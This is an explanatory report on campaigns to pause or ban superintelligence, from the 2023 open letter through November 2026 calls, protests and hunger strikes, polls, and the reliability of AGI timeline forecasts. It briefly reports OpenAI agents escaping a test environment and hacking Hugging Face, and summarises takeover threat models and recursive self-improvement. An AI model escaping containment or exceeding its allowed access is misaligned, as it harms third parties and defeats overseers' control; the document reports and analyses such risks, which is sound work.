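The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year. A pause that began with the letter would have ended in late September 2023, about halfway through that period, so users would probably not have noticed a difference while it lasted.

The pause's effect would have come later, because models take time to train and test. If the models that ended GPT-4's lead in 2024 were tested for as long as GPT-4 was, their training finished around September 2023, during the proposed pause. A strict halt could then have extended GPT-4's lead by up to six months, to about autumn 2024. Companies could have made up some of the delay by stockpiling chips and data.

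The pause would have affected some developers more than others. According to Altman, OpenAI was not going to train GPT-5 before mid-November anyway, so the pause would not have delayed its next flagship model. Google, or anyone else whose next model was likely to beat GPT-4, would have had to wait. A newcomer such as X.AI could have trained models up to GPT-4's level without breaking the rule.

The limit might also have missed some important progress. Altman told the MIT audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways, according to AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023).

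The pause would have delayed AI by at most half a year, which is very little compared with Yudkowsky's thirty years. It might have been worth more as practice, because the companies would have had to agree on a compute limit and find some way to show each other that they were keeping to it. It was a relatively easy time to try, since OpenAI, the leading company, said it had nothing to train, though most of the burden would have fallen on its rivals.

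### What the institute and the signatories said it achieved

In an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said his main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether AI should slow down. He thought many had been anxious but afraid of being called scaremongers. By that standard he considered the letter an overwhelming success, citing Senate hearings and polls in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, also said he had signed to make experts' growing fears known.

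Tegmark now relied on short timelines far more than the letter had. He told Albergotti that company leaders and leading researchers had shortened their timelines from decades to two years or even one, and that forecasts on Metaculus put AGI in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of it. He added that he did not know when any of this would happen. The two years ended in September 2025. More than a year later, forecasters such as Lifland still put the full automation of AI research in the future, so the shortest timelines Tegmark reported were too short, at least for AI that can do all of that research.

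Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute reported in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The institute now asked for registration of large computing resources, audits of powerful systems, and licences that companies would get only by proving a system safe before deploying it. It did not repeat the request for a six-month pause, and Aguirre complained that the companies acknowledged a possible need for a pause but would not say when or how they would slow down.

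The signatories who commented on the anniversary disagreed about how much had changed. Bengio praised governments for their openness. Marcus saw "a lot of talk" and too little action, since no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to revealing what data it trained its models on.

Nobody can separate the letter's influence from that of ChatGPT, which had already made AI a political subject. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in 2021, two years before the letter. By the letter's first anniversary, the United States had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had held a summit, and the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act. Aguirre applauded all three, but wrote that the technology had advanced faster than the rules, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety measures because the companies had shown that they would put speed first.

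## What did later calls to halt superintelligence ask for?

The first major appeal after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May 2023, asked only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a priority. It set no deadline, named no government or company, and did not specify what giving priority to the risk would involve, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it. Hinton did too, although he had expected a pause to push the research into China.

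The sentence was still useful to people who wanted a halt, because in it the technology's developers publicly acknowledged that it might kill everyone. When Russell defended a ban on superintelligence two years later, he based his case on the chance of extinction "according to its developers".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more than the six-month pause in its 2023 letter. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. These conditions are a minimum, so governments could keep the ban after both were met. The statement does not say who would impose the ban or how anyone would check compliance, whereas the 2023 letter called on governments to step in if the laboratories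 did not act.

The Future of Life Institute launched the statement with hundreds of signatures, and the total later reached tens of thousands. The signatories it highlighted included figures from across American politics, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They also included five Nobel laureates, among them Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed, as did the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti, several evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The institute listed no chief executive of a leading AI company among its notable names.

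The demand itself contains no date. The institute noted in a short preamble, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". A signatory could agree that companies have this aim without believing they would succeed. The institute went further in its press announcement, writing that leading experts believe such systems are less than ten years away. A short timeline makes the ban more urgent, but the two conditions would be just as reasonable if superintelligence were due in 2060.

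The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present, unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the last figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, since the 95% may include people with no opinion and people who would welcome fast development under some rules. The 64% is a better measure of support for the ban, though it covers only the first of the two conditions for lifting it.

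Not all the signatories expected the ban to end. Bengio spoke of finding out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that someone may build it one day. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power people "could neither understand nor control". If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was controllable, so the first condition would make the ban permanent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligence completely unnecessary. Because the ban had conditions, people who want superintelligence later and people who never want it could sign the same text.

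### A halt that needs no date

A month before the statement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

They begin with how companies make AI. Training adjusts a model's weights instead of spelling out its behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell from the weights what the system is trying to do. They also argue that training a system to behave in a certain way doesn't make it want what its trainers want. Their analogy is evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but humans then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, they say, a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody chose, and very few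 possible goals are best served by keeping people alive. The AI would want the energy and materials that people depend on, and it would have reason to stop people from building a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the AI would win. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves either, but can predict that it will win.

They decline to say when any of this will happen. They think it is easy to predict that someone will build superintelligence if the world allows it, but very hard to predict the year, because scientists have often misjudged how near a breakthrough was. They argue that if nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, a limit just above today's largest training runs may already be too high. They suggest making it illegal to hold more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw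 publishing research on more efficient AI methods, because better methods let fewer chips do the same work. Their institute has since drafted a similar treaty.

The AI Futures Project's case for a pause depends on its timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if an AI able to replace a company's human researchers is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the group's forecasters thought it likely in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If better measurements put the true figure near the bottom of that range, the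 group's case for pausing at once would weaken, but Yudkowsky and Soares's case would not be affected.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case is hard to discredit because their forecast names no year, whereas Tegmark's two-year timelines of 2023 have already run out. But without a date, their argument rests almost entirely on their near-certainty that superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal. Somebody who puts the chance at 10% and expects great benefits from AI will want to know how long a halt would last and what would be lost. Both answers depend partly on when superintelligence would arrive. If it is 40 years off, a strict ban now could give up decades of useful AI to prevent something a later ban could also prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that nobody will know when only a few years remain. That is a good reply to people who want to wait for proof that superintelligence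 is close, but it is less persuasive to people who think the early signs would be hard to miss.

### The calls of November 2026

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and three prominent calls for a halt followed within two weeks. All three named kinds of work that companies were already doing, whereas the 2025 statement named only superintelligence.

| Who made the call | What should stop | Who should stop it | Until when |
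|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Progress in the algorithms behind frontier models | The leading AI companies | They can protect their models and research secrets (accounts of this condition differ) |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | The whole industry, then countries under an international agreement | People know with high confidence how to build superintelligence safely |
| Ralston | Work on recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence | Everyone building frontier AI, including individual researchers | There is clear evidence that the systems are safe |

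Christiano made his case in three lectures in Toronto, which began on 9 November, and in the interview with Patel a week later. In an AI takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who took on the US military. He told Patel that the chance of a takeover within the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought there was about a one-in-three chance that companies on their current course would have superintelligence within a year.

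In the first lecture, Christiano called the risk high over the next three years and meaningful within six to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that he gave the near-term window as six to 18 months in the second. His estimate of roughly even odds applies to a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can, which he hopes will not happen. He warned his audience that the numbers are not based on a model or a comparable past event, and that another expert might say 10% or 90%. They show how worried an experienced researcher is, but they are not measurements, so the difference between 12 and 18 months doesn't show that the evidence changed.

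Summaries of Christiano's call differ on what would end the pause. According to Patel, the companies should wait until they can secure their models' weights and their research secrets. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gives the same condition and adds that only "certain kinds" of algorithmic progress would stop. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), says the pause would last until both security and alignment are ready. The introduction to the published lectures refers to security, governance and risk management good enough for the companies to slow down later.

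The choice between these versions could change the length of the pause by decades. Companies know roughly how to improve security, by giving fewer people access, protecting computers better and controlling research results more tightly. Nobody knows what it would take to align a superintelligence, though McAleese guessed about 50 years. If only better security is required, Christiano is asking for a fairly short pause that would make a longer one possible when it is needed. On Mowshowitz's reading, he is asking for the long pause now. Christiano's stated reasons best fit the version in the lectures, because he said weak security and immature governance would both make it hard to slow down later.

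Christiano's call for a halt depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive. If it were ten years away, companies could improve their security while they continued their research. He doesn't expect technical obstacles to give them that time, and he told the Toronto audience that there was no evidence progress would slow by itself in the next four years.

The AI Futures Project changed what it asked for when its forecast changed. In July it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under that plan, AI would keep improving until it matched top experts in the mid-2030s. Governments would then pause it, indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Life would change enormously before the pause. In the group's scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Four months after publishing the plan,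 the group said an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement would be ideal.

On 1 December, Lifland (2026) proposed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree an international slowdown. The companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks the United States can't do it alone.

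He wants research and development to stop because stopping pretraining alone achieves so little. His group's model estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

In a plea of 18 November, Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked each AI researcher to "just walk away" from advanced AI and recursive self-improvement. He would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. According to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026), Bengio made a similar appeal in an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving.

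An appeal to individuals needs no treaty, and each researcher can judge whether their own work is dangerous. But the companies can replace those who leave, who are likely to be the people most worried about safety. Ralston also wanted a verifiable agreement with China. Although he subtitled the plea "Time is Short", he gave no forecast. His main argument, that nobody should build such systems without clear evidence that they are safe, applies whether the systems are one year away or thirty.

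### Can anyone ban superintelligence before defining it?

The 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which does not exist yet and which the statement's supporters define in several ways. The preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press announcement describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. An AI that beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but was poor at running a business or raising a child might be banned only under the second definition. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks to count.

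The signatories' comments vary even more. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the US National Security Council, spoke only of AGI, which most definitions place well below superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that by superintelligence the companies really mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. Systems no smarter than those of 2025 could cause many of those harms. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, Greenberg (2026) interviewed Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, and asked early in the interview whether companies that talk of superintelligence want better chatbots or systems that outperform all humans at every cognitive task.

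Critics object that a ban this vague would be either ineffective or far too broad. A company could say it supported the prohibition and go on training, as long as it denied that its next model would be superintelligent. A regulator could test the finished model, but by then somebody would have developed it. A strict regulator could instead treat every large training run as a step towards superintelligence, but that would ban much of the AI industry. The institute says it does not want this, and presents its demand as an alternative to slowing AI down that leaves companies free to build controllable tools for health, energy and education.

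Russell answers that the signatories want adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On this reading, developers have to prove that a system is safe, much as a drug company does for a medicine, and regulators don't need to know in advance exactly how capable a superintelligence would be.

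This helps with the standard of proof but not with who has to meet it. Drug regulators know which products are medicines, but an AI regulator would still need a rule for deciding which projects must prove their safety before they start. Russell's description is also milder than the text he signed, which calls for a "prohibition" and would keep even a provably safe system prohibited until it had public support.

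A better defence is that the statement was meant, according to its preamble, to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and never to be a law. A more exact text would probably have lost some of their support. That leaves the exact wording to legislators such as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 is listed in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

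The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by banning any toxic chemical that a state means to use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented, and listing known substances for inspectors to look for. Drafters could likewise ban superintelligence in general terms and list activities that inspectors can measure. Exceeding Yudkowsky and Soares's chip limit would be an obvious first entry. But there is no test for whether a training run will lead to superintelligence, as there was for whether a chemical was poisonous.

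Every measurable substitute misses something. A compute limit alone doesn't cover better algorithms, so Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research. Christiano targets those algorithms, but a new training method may begin as a few lines of code, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect than a building full of chips. The ban on recursive self-improvement that Ralston wants would have to prohibit some of the work companies already do and allow the rest. In the essay Lifland was replying to, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic has for years used AI for mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters training data. He places this at one end of a spectrum, with AI that builds its successors unaided at the other. Combining several limits would make some of these gaps matter less, but each added limit would affect more harmless work.

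Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company pausing voluntarily can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition for a whole industry. It could stop all its frontier training runs, or its small capability experiments as well, and move the staff to alignment and products. Other companies and governments could then help adapt and tighten the definition. Outsiders would have to trust the company's account of which projects it had stopped, at least at first, but they would have a working definition to criticise, which the 2025 statement does not provide.

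## How do grassroots pause campaigns use the claim that little time is left?

The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI hold street protests to demand a halt to AI development, which they warn could cause human extinction. PauseAI stays within the law and asks for a pause, while Stop AI blocks office doors and wants a permanent ban.

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group wants to pause frontier AI development until people can prove it is safe and keep it under democratic control. By October 2026 it had campaign groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The UK branch wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the global organisation could fund it only until the end of June 2026, and that it was looking for donations to keep operating.

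PauseAI's demand depends on proof of safety, so somebody who expects AGI in 2050 could support it.

Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI, which doesn't allow civil disobedience, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI, which it defines as AI that is more intelligent and economically productive than any one person in every domain. It argues that no experiment could show that such a system would stay safe forever, so no evidence could justify lifting the ban. It also wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level. They would start with any neural network trained with more than 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 took, and then lower the limit to 10^12.

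The second limit looks like a mistake. Stop AI compares it with IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and ran at 80 trillion operations per second. Watson would have reached the limit in an eightieth of a second. Almost any useful neural network takes more calculation than that to train, including many that have nothing to do with AGI. Stop AI accepts that removing these networks too quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but prefers that to extinction.

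If nobody can ever prove AGI safe, the reason to ban it is the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Stop AI uses short timelines mainly to persuade people to take personal risks now. In its proposal, written around the turn of 2025, it warned that AGI might arrive within a year or two and told supporters that criminal records don't matter "if we're all dead".

### Blocking the door

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained shut the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down outside it. OpenAI employees called the police, who offered to let the protest continue on the pavement a few feet away. When the protesters refused to move, officers cut the chain and cited them, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial in 2026. A jury convicted her on four misdemeanour counts,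 and the judge dismissed one of them. She began seven days in jail on 14 August.

NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence. This defence asks jurors to excuse a crime because it was meant to prevent a greater harm. Courts normally require the harm to be imminent and the defendant to show that there was no lawful alternative, so the defence is strongest for someone who can show that time is short. Stuart Russell testified about how hard it is to guarantee that advanced AI will be safe. Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, and these jurors may have doubted that the danger was real, that it was near, or that chaining a door would help prevent it.

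Stop AI wants 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, to join peaceful protests. It bases this target on a study by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which found that campaigns of that relative size had a very high success rate and that nonviolent campaigns were about twice as effective as violent ones. But Chenoweth was studying attempts to overthrow governments, and Stop AI applies the result to AI policy by calling the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people.

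The plan is also hard to reconcile with Stop AI's forecast, because a group that expects AGI in a year or two has little time to recruit 12 million people. Stop AI also intends to win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia do the same. Its quicker alternative is for a small group to barricade AI offices and data centres repeatedly. So far the police have ended the blockades by making arrests or cutting chains. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention to San Francisco's City Hall because politicians were the ones who needed to stop the companies.

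PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, considers such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to turn the public against the whole movement and let AI companies dismiss campaigners as criminals. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, observed that AI safety has been surprisingly reluctant to take drastic measures for a movement about the apocalypse. Critics can read that reluctance as a sign that campaigners don't believe their own timelines, but Fournes's position is consistent with believing that little time is left. If blockades lose more support than they win, a short timeline makes them worse, because the movement would have less time to recover from the backlash.

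Urgency can also tempt people to go further than either group would. Stop AI says it will do everything possible "short of violence" and will condemn anyone who becomes violent. In April 2026 a protester threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house.

### At the doors of DeepMind and Anthropic

PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 hardly depended on the claim that little time is left. The group accused the company of breaking its safety commitments, which anyone could check by comparing the company's past conduct with its promises. PauseAI calls this its biggest protest up to then, though it drew only a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*.

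The claim that little time is left was central to the hunger strikes of September 2025. On 1 September, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. "We are in an emergency," he wrote two days later, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Within days, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a strike outside DeepMind, and Denys Sheremet joined him.

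The strikers asked for different things. Thubron (2025) reported in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* that Reichstadter wanted Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and do everything in his power to end the race. Trazzi asked only that Hassabis say he would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. The condition made this a small commitment for DeepMind. Trazzi hoped that if enough company heads publicly made the same promise, a coordinated pause would follow.

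Neither company responded, according to UnHerd. Trazzi gave up after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days.

In November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. His main demand was that the company "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement, which campaigners could by then point to as something companies were already doing. He also wanted Anthropic to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end the strike if Anthropic met any one of them (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). The easiest to meet was probably warning users that AI might kill everyone.

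On the eighth day of the strike, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining. Callender was still fasting two days later. The delay fell far short of what he had asked for, because the company went on using AI to develop AI.

### The marches of 2026

In late February about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the organisers counted 500 over the day. They wanted the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI ran the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns for legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Many marchers came because of present-day problems. Some told Transformer that people mostly use AI for frivolous things and that it might harm their ability to think.

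That July, Trazzi led more than 200 people to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He wanted an international agreement that included China and would stop the training of more capable models but leave existing ones in use. One placard read "it's not too late to regulate", according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

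More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day it listed on the stock exchange. They included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Coxon called for a ban and warned that Anthropic was one of the few organisations that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Stop AI members then blocked the entrance, and police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported. Anthropic agreed with the protesters about part of the danger, having already acknowledged in its share prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision.

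Two days later, hundreds of people marched through London to Downing Street behind PauseAI UK, this time with extinction as the theme. A marcher called Chris said experts were warning that AI could pass human level and reach superintelligence "within as little as one or two years", and he wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

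Pull the Plug called its own national march for 5 December. Its *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and the spread of data centres among the reasons to attend. A campaign based on these complaints is no weaker if superintelligence arrives late. But Pull the Plug asks for regulation and democratic oversight, and a government could grant both without delaying superintelligence.

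### What the polls ask

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public already supports them. Stop AI relies on 2023 surveys by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours tighter control of AI. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll alongside the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both pollsters therefore had an interest in the result.

| Poll of Americans | What respondents agreed with | Share |
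|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI development should slow down | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | There should be limits on how powerful models become, even if US companies risk falling behind China | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | Regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% |
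| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | AI needs robust regulation | 73% |

Milder measures get more support. In 2023, 72% wanted AI to slow down, but only 63% wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. In 2025, robust regulation was nine points more popular than a conditional ban. Two thirds favoured limits even when the question mentioned China, but that question was about restricting models in general, so it doesn't show how much support a ban on superintelligence would lose if China were mentioned.

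Stop AI goes beyond this evidence when it claims that most of the public already wants AI development to stop, because none of these questions were about that. They also didn't mention a date, so the answers can't show whether people support a ban more when they hear that superintelligence is close.

Agreeing with a poll question is also a weak commitment. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a campaigner conceded that most Americans probably did not yet feel strongly about the issue, and that it takes little effort to click an answer to a question framed in a certain way. The 63% who wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence would be well over 100 million adults, while the marches drew a few hundred people each.

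### Does urgency recruit people or discourage them?

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups give some evidence that alarming news recruits people. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They reached 681 in the week that Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". It is unclear whether people signed up because his warning included a date or because he was an insider who had just given up his job.

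Sign-up counts also leave out people who heard the same news and gave up. Emma, a bartender who joined Pull the Plug after that summer's news, said it was easy to "fall into a spiral that it's too late", and that confronting executives showed people they weren't powerless. At a 2024 protest outside Microsoft in New York, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the most common objection from passers-by was that AI doom was inevitable, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). His evidence comes from one afternoon on one street, but it suggests that some people already accept the danger and doubt only that anyone can stop it. Hearing that little time is left would probably make them more doubtful.

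### When a date passes

Stop AI supports its warning with five forecasts, by Elon Musk, Altman and DeepMind's Shane Legg. The dates have now passed for three of them, two by Musk and a remark by Altman that he was looking forward to AGI in 2025. Stop AI is still campaigning to prevent AGI, so it evidently doesn't think those three came true.

The missed dates have not visibly hurt the movement. Two of the three had passed by the end of 2025, and the 2026 protests were larger than earlier ones. But the incidents of that summer may have hidden any loss of trust, so a year with fewer incidents would be a better test.

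Missed dates are a problem even for campaigners whose forecasts are good. Suppose a group correctly warns that there is a 20% chance of AGI within two years. There is an 80% chance that the two years will end without AGI and the warning will look like a false alarm. If the odds stay the same for each two-year period, there is a 67% chance that AGI will arrive within a decade, but a group that repeats its warning every two years may have raised four apparent false alarms by then. Giving the probability along with the date would help, but placards have little room for it. Chris was careful to say that superintelligence could "potentially" arrive within one or two years, but somebody repeating his warning could easily drop that word.

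Campaigns take a greater risk when they set a deadline for action than when they forecast the arrival of AGI. If AGI arrives later than forecast, a campaign can call it a lucky escape and carry on. In November 2026 Common Dreams reported a warning by Geoffrey Hinton that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act before it was too late. If that year passes without a law, campaigners will have to say either that the cause is lost or that the deadline was wrong. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari avoided this problem by saying that action "can't wait until 2027", which expresses urgency without saying when it will be too late.

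### Acting early because the date is uncertain

Stop AI admits that AGI may not arrive in the next year or two, but argues that expecting it too soon is a safer mistake than expecting it too late. If five years go by without AGI, the group says, "then that is fine", but if AGI arrives in one or two and nobody has prepared, there will be no way to turn a superintelligence off. Katja Grace, who was at the November blockade, makes a similar comparison between stopping AI too much and too little.

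Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive justifies acting early only if acting early requires little sacrifice. A march requires little, as does Trazzi's request to Hassabis. Preparing for a treaty is also a small burden compared with having none when it is needed, which is why Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on it despite forecasts more than a decade apart. Stop AI's full programme would require much more. If governments destroyed every model at GPT-4's level and phased out most neural networks, and AGI then turned out to be forty years away, the loss would be enormous. Uncertainty about the date therefore supports PauseAI's demand better than Stop AI's, particularly if the pause is short enough to be reversed when the forecasts change.

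## How good is the evidence that little time is left?

Advocates of a pause often take their dates from the people they want to stop, as Stop AI did with its five forecasts and Tegmark with his two-year timelines. Legislators have also heard such forecasts first-hand. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that a lack of knowledge keeps most people from carrying out a large biological attack, and that AI might fill that gap within two to three years.

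### What company heads have predicted

| Who and when | Milestone | Date given | Due by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Probably 2025, within two years | Yes, by April 2026 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer | No; 3,000 days would end in December 2032 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI", better than Nobel laureates in most fields | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | Only the earliest date |
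| Altman, November 2024 | AGI | 2025 | Yes |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | Three to six months | Yes, by September 2025 |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AI with all the mental abilities of people | Five to ten years | No; 2030 to 2035 |

Musk's forecast has failed, since even the AI Futures Project still puts such AI in the future. Altman's remark about 2025 was an offhand answer to an interviewer who asked what he was looking forward to, and campaigners who count it as a forecast overstate it. Amodei's forecast about code was nearly right for some teams at Anthropic, but not for the software industry as a whole.

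Amodei's Senate warning did better. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. That is weaker than saying the model could do so, and Anthropic was judging its own chief executive's forecast. Still, people could check the warning because Amodei had named a specific ability and a period of a few years. His forecast of powerful AI is harder to check because it allows for almost any date after 2025.

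Hassabis gave the most distant dates for AGI. He runs a laboratory whose parent company makes large profits from advertising and doesn't need to rely on AI alone to attract investors, though this may be unrelated to his dates.

Company heads know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release, but they also gain when people expect very capable AI soon. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Anthropic, in its prospectus, cited an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's global economic impact through 2031 and called it probably too low. Investors will find such figures easier to believe if they think very capable AI is close. Lawmakers who think so will want advice from the few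 people who have seen the newest models, which gives company heads influence over regulation.

An advocate who distrusts a company's claims that its models are safe needs a reason to trust the dates it gives. One good reason would be that a statement goes against the company's interest, as Anthropic's statement about its own speed does. Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then, so admitting it had reached the threshold would be awkward.

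In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold. By early November Anthropic was warning investors that it might "imminently" cross the threshold, and 80,000 Hours reports that a later filing placed the company above it.

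Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which makes these statements more credible than a date given in an interview. They also show that Anthropic's public account lagged behind its private data, the opposite of what a critic of AI hype would expect. But Anthropic was describing its present speed, and predicting a date for AGI requires further assumptions.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

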